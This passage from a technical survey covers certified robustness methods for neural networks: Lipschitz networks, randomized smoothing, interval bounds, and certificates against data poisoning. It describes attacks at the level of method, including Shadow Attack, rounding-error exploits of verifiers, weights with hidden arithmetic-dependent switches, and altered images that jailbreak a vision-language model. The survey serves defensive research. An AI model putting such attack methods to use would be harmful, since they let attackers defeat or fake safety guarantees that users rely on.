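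In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) replaced $g$ with a single convolution. The sum $x + \mathrm{Conv}(x)$ is then itself a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight of each channel, so a program can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. The nonlinear functions sit between the blocks. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, their LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60%, while a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12 and failed to train with 18.

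They also replaced GloRo's loss, which penalizes only the nearest rival class, with the EMMA loss, which penalizes all rivals at once. When only the nearest rival is penalized, pushing it away can let another take its place. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the nearest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

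With 86 million parameters, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. But the radius is very small, since an attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over a 224 × 224 image can alter each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

### How LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters

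Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed most of the extra work that had kept these networks small. Their optimizer multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A), \qquad A^T = -A.$$

The exponential of such an $A$ is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. An exact matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but large models train with small steps, which make $A$ small. The program uses only $I + A + \frac{1}{2}A^2$ for the smallest steps and adds terms as $A$ grows. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in two dimensions, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in a billion, while $I + A$ alone would change them by one part in 20,000. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to stop errors from building up.

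Convolutions are hard to keep orthogonal, so LipNeXt has none in its main blocks. Instead, it shifts some channels of the image's internal representation one position left, right, up or down and leaves the others in place. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues state as a theorem that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their proof has a faulty step, and the claim fails for some kernels as wide as the image. The claim holds whenever the image is at least twice as wide as the kernel, as it is in practice.

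Shifting a quarter of the channels gave a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 53.6% with no shifts and 67.4% with all channels shifted. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift, so information from neighbouring positions spreads through the whole representation.

The activation function, β-Abs, replaces a fixed share $\beta$ of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU loses the size of negative numbers, while an absolute value keeps it. At $\beta = 0.5$, β-Abs combined with a rotation can reproduce MinMax, the activation in LiResNet, which sorts pairs of numbers. This follows from

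$$\max(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + b + |a-b|\right)$$

and the matching formula for the minimum. The default is $\beta = 0.75$.

These operations also work in low-precision arithmetic, which modern graphics cards process much faster. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters.

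### How much comes from size

The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. "Generated images" means the team added images from a diffusion model to the training set.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
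| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Without them, the largest LipNeXt scored only 3.6 points higher than BRONet, despite having 23 times as many parameters, and some of that gain must come from its new design. Size improves clean accuracy more, and LipNeXt leads there by 7.7 points. Nobody has yet reported both gains together on ImageNet.

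Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size more directly on 400 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. Widening the same design from 64 million to one billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters. Increasing depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

On CIFAR-10, data matters more than model size. Quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, and adding generated images raised it to 79.2%. At the larger radius of 108/255, quadrupling the network without adding images lowered certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3%, probably because the network overfit, learning large margins on its training images that don't carry over to new ones. With the generated images, it reached 54.9%. Generated images also have diminishing returns, and *Lipschitz Thinking*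 cites a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Rounding errors and the word "deterministic"

Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling, but rounding can still make them false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computed exactly, because the network it certified still rounded when it ran. Someone who controlled the weights could make the certifier wrongly approve ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball and allows for that in the certificate.

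The estimate of $L$ can also be wrong. Many systems, including LiResNet, estimate how much a layer stretches vectors with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. LipNeXt doesn't need this estimate, but it trains in low precision, so the accuracy of the whole computation matters more.

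### The four methods side by side

The table combines the strongest results for each method with figures from earlier sections. It also needs a parameter count for CNN7, which papers rarely give. The standard CIFAR-10 version has five convolutional layers, with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 channels, and two fully connected layers, with 512 and 10 neurons. It has about 17.2 million parameters, 16.8 million of them in the first fully connected layer. For Tiny ImageNet, Mao and colleagues double the stride of the last convolution, which keeps the total at about 17.3 million.

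| Method and network | Parameters | Numbers per input | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Cost per input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser and classifier | 857 million | 150,528 (ImageNet) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 52.4% | 10,000 runs, several minutes | probabilistic |
| Interval training, CNN7 | 17 million | 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.1% | 26 seconds on average | deterministic |
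| Interval training, CNN7 | 17 million | 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.8% | 4 seconds on average | deterministic |
| Interval training, CNN7 | 17 million | 12,288 (Tiny ImageNet) | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 30.7% | up to 1,000 seconds | deterministic |
| Complete verification, adversarially trained CNN7 | 17 million | 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ∞, 2/255 | about 0% | over 1,000 seconds | deterministic |
| Complete verification, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 (ImageNet) | varies | none reported, but proved 18 of 18 chosen properties | within the competition's time limit | deterministic |
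| Lipschitz, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 150,528 (ImageNet) | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2% | one run | deterministic |
| Lipschitz, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 150,528 (ImageNet) | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | one run | deterministic |

The Tiny ImageNet figure comes from Kaulen and colleagues. The interval training rows also rely on complete verification. The two LipNeXt rows are for separately trained networks, so no single network achieves both results.

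At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt, using a model with less than half as many parameters. LipNeXt is still the better choice for uses that need immediate certificates and only a small radius, because it runs once per image.

### Three meanings of scale

Smoothing reaches the largest models, since it works with any network that the user has the compute to run thousands of times. LipNeXt follows with two billion parameters, then complete verification with 138 million and interval training with 17 million. Interval training stays small mainly because its bounds widen with depth. De Palma and colleagues measured the interval loss of untrained networks on CIFAR-10. CNN7's loss was almost a hundred times that of a five-layer network, and the loss of PreactResNet18, a residual network, was several orders of magnitude higher still. Mao and colleagues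 tried interval training with 3 to 13 layers, and their results were consistent with the usual choice of seven.

Ranking the methods by input size gives a different order. Smoothing, Lipschitz networks and complete verification have all handled ImageNet images with 150,528 input values, while the largest images CNN7 has handled have 12,288. But as images grow, a fixed ℓ2 radius guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius, a loss that interval certificates avoid. On Tiny ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters certifies 18.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.97/255. CNN7 certifies 30.7% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 with a fifteenth of the parameters.

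On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. The best LipNeXt, which has 512 million parameters and was trained with generated images, reaches a certified accuracy of 55.8% at this radius, compared with 65.1% for CNN7 at 2/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is much higher, at 92.7% against 79.2%. It also certifies against much larger ℓ2 attacks, because an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.008, about a fiftieth of LipNeXt's.

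Lipschitz networks do much worse when there are more classes. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 drops from 73.2% on CIFAR-10 to 44.1% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10. When Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet at a radius of 1, going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered both clean and certified accuracy by 30%, while an ordinary network lost 10%. They suggest that a robust network must keep a gap of twice the radius between the regions of any two classes, which gets harder with more classes.

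Smoothing works much better with 1,000 classes. At $\sigma = 1.0$, off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing classifies a larger share of images correctly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For a complete verifier, each extra class adds only one more margin to check, and the network's design matters more than the number of classes. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN did better on CIFAR-100 residual networks than on much smaller CIFAR-10 transformers. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also applied interval training to 1,000 classes, using ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64.

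### Vision-language models

Most large models today are transformers, and their central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its output can change ever faster as the input values grow. In 2023, Hu and colleagues tried replacing attention with operations that have a known Lipschitz constant. Their best transformer variant, which had no attention, certified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet. A variant with a Lipschitz form of attention certified 56.6%.

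Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the model's outputs. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, so there is no fixed list of classes to vote on. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a second language model that classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. Their program adds noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged and takes a majority vote of the labels. The certificate proves that no change to the image smaller than the certified ℓ2 radius can turn a "harmless" majority into a "harmful" one, but it does not cover changes to the prompt.

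The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, with the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the judge. The harmful prompts came from an earlier attack in which altered images made a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Certifying with 1,000 noisy copies took about 38 seconds on four A100 GPUs. With 100 copies it took 2.8 seconds, but the average radius was about half the radius from 10,000 copies.

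Seferis and colleagues argue that a judge who errs less than half the time can't make the certified radius too large, but their proof assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose that 60% of the answers are harmless, and that the judge recognizes all of these but also passes a fifth of the harmful ones. The judge then labels 68% of the answers harmless, and the certified radius is too large for the answers themselves, though it remains valid for the judge's verdicts.

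The radius is also small compared with many image attacks. At their $\sigma$ of 0.5, the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify is about an eighth of the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value in a 224 × 224 image. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* instead certifies robustness to variations in shape, size or style. It defines these variations with text prompts and checks whether the prediction stays the same up to a stated extent of variation.

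### Text models with a running state

Interval bounds have reached text through models that read one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep a summary of fixed size, the state. In Mamba, a well-known model of this type, each number in the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $u_t$ carries the new information. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show that the repeated update adds no looseness of its own to the intervals in such models. Suppose $a_t$ is always 0.9 and an attacker can move each $u_t$ by 0.01. The uncertainty in the state then never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, however long the text is.

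This depends on the form of the update. If the update also rotates the state, the intervals can grow without limit while the true uncertainty shrinks. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step shortens every vector to 85% of its length but widens the interval box by 20%. In the older LSTM and GRU designs they trained, the intervals grew to their maximum width after a few dozen tokens.

Their certificates allow two kinds of change, either of which can affect every token at once. One moves each number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, by up to a fixed amount. This is an ℓ∞ ball in embedding space, which users can't type into directly. The other replaces words with any of up to eight near-synonyms. The certificates for text of unlimited length mainly cover a document preceded by any number of copies of the same passage, with different changes allowed in each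 copy. On one task, small models similar to minGRU, a simplified GRU, had over 80% clean accuracy, and their certificates for this repeated text were within a few points of those for the document alone. Mamba's clean accuracy was below 78% in two of three training runs.

Neither kind of change includes inserting or deleting text. A Lipschitz method from 2025 covers insertions and deletions. It measures the distance between two texts, and therefore its certified radius, by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

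## What a certificate leaves unprotected

An inference-time certificate covers one function and the inputs near one example. Someone who deploys a certified classifier usually wants assurance that no attacker can make the system fail. That conclusion follows from the certificate only if four further premises hold.

1. The attacker's change stays inside the norm ball.
2. The certified answer is correct.
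3. The deployed program computes the function that the verifier checked.
4. The guarantee covers the inputs that matter to the user.

The proof establishes none of these, and each can fail in practice.

### Large changes that are hard to notice

The norm ball is a proxy for changes too faint to notice, but many changes outside a small ball are also hard to notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this in *Breaking certified defenses*, using changes that vary smoothly across an image and mostly lighten or darken it. Such a change can have a large ℓ2 norm and still look natural. Their method, Shadow Attack, searches for an altered image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, so that a smoothed classifier returns that label with a large certified radius. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered image of a black swan "hook" and certified that label.

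The less restricted of the attack's two versions succeeded on every test image for which the classifier didn't abstain. The table shows the average certified radius for unmodified images and for attacked ones.

| Data set | σ | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
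| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images get larger radii on average. That is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it holds only at σ = 0.25, and only by a small margin. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

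An image can be altered so that the classifier mislabels it and still certifies the wrong label. Such a certificate has been called "spoofed", although it is valid, because no image within the stated radius of the altered one gets a different label. The altered image lies far from the original. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so if a correctly labelled original has a radius of 0.47 and its mislabelled copy has a radius of 0.65, the two images are at least 1.12 apart. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about five brightness steps out of 255.

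Networks trained with interval bounds have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked eight large CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. On average, the networks certified a wrong label for 32.7% of attacked images and the right label for 28.8% of unmodified images.

An attacker can also leave the certified ball with a change that is small in another norm. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, for example, doesn't cover a change of nine brightness steps to a single pixel value. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a general formula for how much protection carries over from one norm to another in *Position*, a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Turning or shifting a picture slightly can produce a very large distance in any of these norms, because nearly every pixel value changes.

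Researchers usually respond by certifying the other kinds of change as well. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so the set of possible attacks is much smaller than a ball in thousands of dimensions. TSS, a method that Linyi Li and colleagues published in 2021, applies smoothing to images rotated by many closely spaced angles and proves that every angle in between gives an image within the certified radius of one of those images. It certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

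Patches, such as a printed sticker in view of a camera, need a different proof because the attacker can change the pixels under the patch without limit. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks part of the image, trying enough positions that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the classifier labels the image correctly under every pair of masks, a rule for combining its predictions returns the right label wherever the patch is. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, with 83.9% clean accuracy.

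These extensions of the guarantee each cover only one family of changes, such as rotations or patches. Shadow Attack uses neither, and nobody has a mathematical description of every change a person would fail to notice.

### A certificate for the wrong answer

Researchers can report certified accuracy because their test images are labeled. A deployed classifier receives unlabeled images, so its user can't tell whether a certified prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate can accompany either a correct or an incorrect prediction, so it gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image.

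Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses the certified radius to avoid searching where no adversarial example can exist. It found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates.

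That advice is easy to follow, but it probably doesn't protect much. Every example such an attack finds still lies outside the certified ball. An attacker who has the network can also compute the radius themselves, and for randomized smoothing they need only the base classifier's outputs.

The certificate is more useful when the defender has reason to believe that the attacker can't change an image by more than some distance. A certified radius at least that large then shows, as Cullen and colleagues accept, that the attack didn't change the label. The original label may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause that error.

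### Rounding errors inside the radius

Rounding errors can make a certificate false even when the theorem behind it is correct. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this systematically. They found inputs that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims, and built networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

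Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors in certification using unmodified test images and networks. They searched for image changes that just reach the decision boundary, then tried tiny variations to find one inside a certified radius that rounding had made slightly too large.

Rounding also affects the computed length of the change to the input, so the attack's success was measured under two rules. The lenient rule requires the computed length to be within the certified radius, while the strict rule requires a guaranteed upper limit on the true length to be within it. Against random linear classifiers, whose certificates should be exact, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time under the lenient rule and 5% under the strict one. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest success rates were 23.24% under the lenient rule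 and 0.16% under the strict one.

Jin and colleagues tested neural networks only under the lenient rule. β-CROWN wrongly verified 53 of 2,078 attacked images for a network with one hidden neuron, and a general-purpose solver wrongly verified 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. The attack's success rate against randomized smoothing on MNIST reached 21.11%, although the permitted failure probability was 0.1%.

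The problem is usually less serious than the percentages make it look. In one MNIST example the rounding error was in the thirteenth decimal place, and an image file with 256 brightness levels can't store a difference that small. A certificate with so small an error still gives almost all the protection it promises. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't prove the certificates correct, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with huge inputs for which the error reached about 1,000.

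Their remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number in the calculation with an interval, always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final radius. On the random linear classifiers, this brought the attack's success rate to zero under both rules.

### The network that was verified and the network that runs

Even if the verifier rounds carefully, its certificate may not hold for a deployed program that adds numbers in a different precision or order, because both can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the format can't represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the program subtracts before adding the 1. Graphics cards split long sums among many processors, and the order can vary with the hardware,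 the software library and the number of images in a batch.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added hidden switches to a robust MNIST network. The switches respond to how the arithmetic is carried out and are unaffected by the input. One version of the network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. In another version, the switches respond to the order of addition. When run with PyTorch on a graphics card, that version had 0.11% accuracy with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten at a time.

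Eight well-known verifiers were then tested on the networks in ten set-ups. They included β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

| Hidden switch | Set-ups that passed, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Precision that differs from the verifier's | 0 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 |

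The verifiers failed even though their bounds correctly enclose the network's output in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also enclose the deployed output if the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order as the program and uses the same precision and rounding. If these details are unknown, the deployed output may fall outside the bounds. They suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard, and they attribute the four passes on the harder switch to luck.

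This attack requires control over the network's weights, so it threatens people who download a model from a stranger more than those who train their own. None of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tested triggered the hardest switch. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because few users can list every order in which their software might add numbers. For someone who controls the whole system, a more practical option is to fix the order and precision and verify that exact computation. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, is another possibility.

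### Proofs checked in Lean

Besides rounding, export errors can make the verified network differ from the one that runs. A network normally passes through an export program before verification, and a wrong padding rule or a misplaced mask can slightly change the function it computes. The verifier's proof is then correct for the exported network but may not hold for the one that runs.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, the proof-checking language. Running the network, computing its gradients and bounding its outputs all use that definition. An outside solver may search for a proof, but Lean accepts the result only after checking it against the definition. TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, covering rounding and special values such as infinity.

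Its largest robustness results are tiny by the field's standards. A linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits got 349 of 360 test images right, and Lean certified 318 of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02. On 30 verification problems for a small MNIST network, the bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an outside solver found 13. Speed is also a serious obstacle. One step in training a neural controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds under the exact arithmetic model, roughly 80,000 times longer.

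Lean doesn't check the code that runs on graphics cards. George and colleagues assume that this code agrees with the definition, which users can test. Even the six MNIST proofs rely on Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which its proof checker can't inspect. TorchLean removes the export problem and makes the remaining assumptions explicit, but the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited remains for any network that runs on a graphics card.

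### Inputs outside the benchmark

A certificate for an image is valid wherever the image came from, but certified accuracy is an average over a test set and can change with the set. Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard data sets have limited variety and that results on them may not carry over to other data. They also ask for more context about the radius. A radius of 2 might enclose all the other images in one data set and none in another.

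Certificates don't show how much certified accuracy falls on new kinds of image. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, offers indirect evidence through a public ranking of defences with downloadable networks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an extreme case, and over all the corruptions in the benchmark, one strong ℓ∞-trained network scored 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary one. These networks have no certificates, but the fog results show that robustness inside a ball can come with much worse accuracy in conditions a car's camera will meet.

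Certified accuracy is also an average over images, and an attacker may be free to choose among them. At a certified accuracy of 65%, roughly what CNN7 reaches on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ten random images have a nearly 99% chance of including at least one without a correct, certified answer. An attacker who needs only one success can start from that image. The guarantee is more useful when the attacker has to alter a particular image that the defender has already certified.

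### Security theatre or a partial defence?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They mainly object that the word "guarantee" implies more than the mathematics supports. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples might see no need for other protections, and an attacker could exploit that belief. In their view, the only reliable and actionable information currently comes from the absence of a certificate, which marks an input as risky.

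They want researchers to report memory, running time and how well the work splits across machines, so that users can compare methods. They also want certificates for more kinds of change, and production code that others can audit. The example they want to follow is OpenDP, an open software project for differential privacy with a strict process for checking code and proofs.

They consider two objections. The first is that any certificate improves security, even if it doesn't make a system fully secure. They accept this but expect the false confidence to outweigh the gain. The second is that certification is still research for technical users, who know its limits. They reply that people without that background will eventually rely on the results, so researchers should explain the limits now.

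The case for certificates is stronger than these two objections suggest. A sound certificate rules out every future attack inside its ball, which no uncertified defence can guarantee. None of the failures above refutes a theorem whose assumptions hold. Every classifier, certified or not, is unable to tell clean images from attacked ones. Cullen and colleagues plausibly predict that certificates will make users complacent, but they support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees used as advertising and give no example of a company that dropped other defences because of a certificate.

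Certificates also work much better outside image recognition. A network for aircraft collision avoidance has five inputs, such as distance and speed, and a verifier can check a safety rule over a whole range of them. The engineer writes down the correct behaviour in advance and doesn't have to guess what a person would notice. The first two premises then largely hold by design, so the remaining concerns are the deployed arithmetic and the choice of range. Cullen and colleagues' argument holds for the image classifiers that dominate the field, but it is much weaker for small controllers.

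### What a user gives up for a proof

RobustBench ranks networks by attack-tested accuracy at fixed radii. The table compares the top entries with the best certified accuracies from the earlier sections.

| Data set, norm and radius | Best attack-tested | Clean accuracy of that network | Best certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 40.39% (SortNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 61.4% (rRCM) |
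| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | no comparable result |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.09 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 4/255, well above the 3.81 that smoothing can reach with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies. Smoothing is strongest in the ℓ2 norm, but RobustBench has no ImageNet list for that norm, so smoothed models can't be compared with its entries there either.

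The CIFAR-10 gaps are 33 and 24 percentage points. They overstate the loss of robustness somewhat, because a better attack could lower the attack-tested figures. Much of the ℓ∞ gap probably comes from network size. When both kinds of training use CNN7, the best attack-tested accuracy at 8/255 is only about seven points above the best certified accuracy. Adversarial training can use much larger networks and many generated images, while interval training has so far gained little from greater depth.

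A user who needs a proof at 8/255 gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy. SortNet classifies 54.84% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the leading RobustBench network does better than that even under attack. De Palma and colleagues write that this gap has severely limited the use of certified defences, and that people regard strong attack tests as sufficient for many practical purposes. At that radius, this view is hard to dispute unless the user expects attackers to develop much stronger attacks than AutoAttack and has a safe fallback, such as a human reviewer, for the many images without a certificate.

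Smaller radii offer a better trade-off. On CIFAR-10, off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing with σ = 0.25 keeps 86.6% clean accuracy, so the main drawback is the computation it requires.

A system loses the guarantee if it tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using the certified network when it issues a certificate and a more accurate network otherwise. An attacker can move an image to a point inside its certified ball where the certified network still gives the same answer but no longer has a large enough margin to certify it. The system then switches to the more accurate network, which has no proof of robustness and may be fooled.

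A Lipschitz-bounded network allows a partial fix, because its certified radius shrinks by no more than the distance the image moves. If the system switches to the second network only when the radius falls below 0.25, an image that starts with a radius of 0.5 keeps its guarantee against every change of up to 0.25. The user regains the second network's accuracy on uncertified images, but the other images need twice the radius for the same guarantee.

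## How certificates against poisoned training data work

The certificates described so far treat the network's weights as fixed. A poisoning attacker changes the training data, and so changes the weights. The threat is realistic because training sets are often gathered from many users or scraped from the web, and nobody checks every sample. Researchers have three main ways to prove that a prediction would survive such an attack. They can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, add noise to the training data, or compute bounds on the weights that training could produce.

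### What the attacker may change

A poisoning budget consists of a number of samples, $n$, and a rule for what the attacker may do to them. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, and the voting methods below use these budgets:

| Budget | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | add or remove up to $n$ samples |
| Label flipping | change up to $n$ labels but no images |
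| Bounded alteration | change up to $n$ samples, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$ |
| Substitution | replace up to $n$ samples with anything |

The meaning of $n$ depends on which changes the budget counts. Replacing one sample takes a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate against 20 insertions or deletions covers only 10 replacements. The certificates assume that the attacker knows everything about the training run, including the random seed.

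Certified accuracy here is measured at a poisoning budget instead of a radius, and it assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget against each image separately. A single attack has to use the same poisoned data for every image, so it may do less damage. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the difference for 50 voting models on CIFAR-10. With one sample inserted or deleted, 67.85% of test images were certified individually, while accuracy on the whole test set was certified to be at least 68.79%.

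In older work, Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) bound only overall accuracy and assume that the test data come from the same source as the clean training data. Certificates for single images don't need that assumption.

### Models that share no training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the simplest voting method, DPA:

1. Put each training sample in one of $k$ groups. For images, the program adds up the pixel values, divides by $k$ and uses the remainder as the group number.
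2. Train $k$ models, one on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each new image.

An inserted or deleted sample changes only one group, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the prediction survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

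insertions or deletions, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ wins ties against $c$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote, with 140 for "cat" and 50 for "dog". Each poisoned sample can switch one vote from "cat" to "dog", so 45 samples could tie the classes at 95 votes each. The certificate therefore covers 45 samples if "cat" wins ties and 44 otherwise. If the attacker alters existing samples instead, each one may leave one group and enter another, which can change two votes, so the certificate covers 22 alterations.

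The group a sample goes into must depend only on the sample itself. If the program assigned samples to groups in turn, inserting one could move all the later ones to different groups. Training must also produce the same model from the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each group and fix the random seeds.

Like randomized smoothing, DPA works with any network design. But the program can count all $k$ votes exactly, so the guarantee is deterministic.

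No certificate can exceed $k/2$ samples, because a unanimous vote gives a lead of $k$. A larger $k$ raises this limit but leaves less training data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect with Network-in-Network, a convolutional design from 2013, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

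| Data set | Training images | $k$ | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
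| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A model can learn handwritten digits from 20 images, but it needs more for CIFAR-10. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers nine samples, or 0.018% of the training set. Even at that level, clean accuracy drops to 70%, compared with 91% for a CNN7 trained on all the data without regard to robustness.

### When only the labels can be wrong

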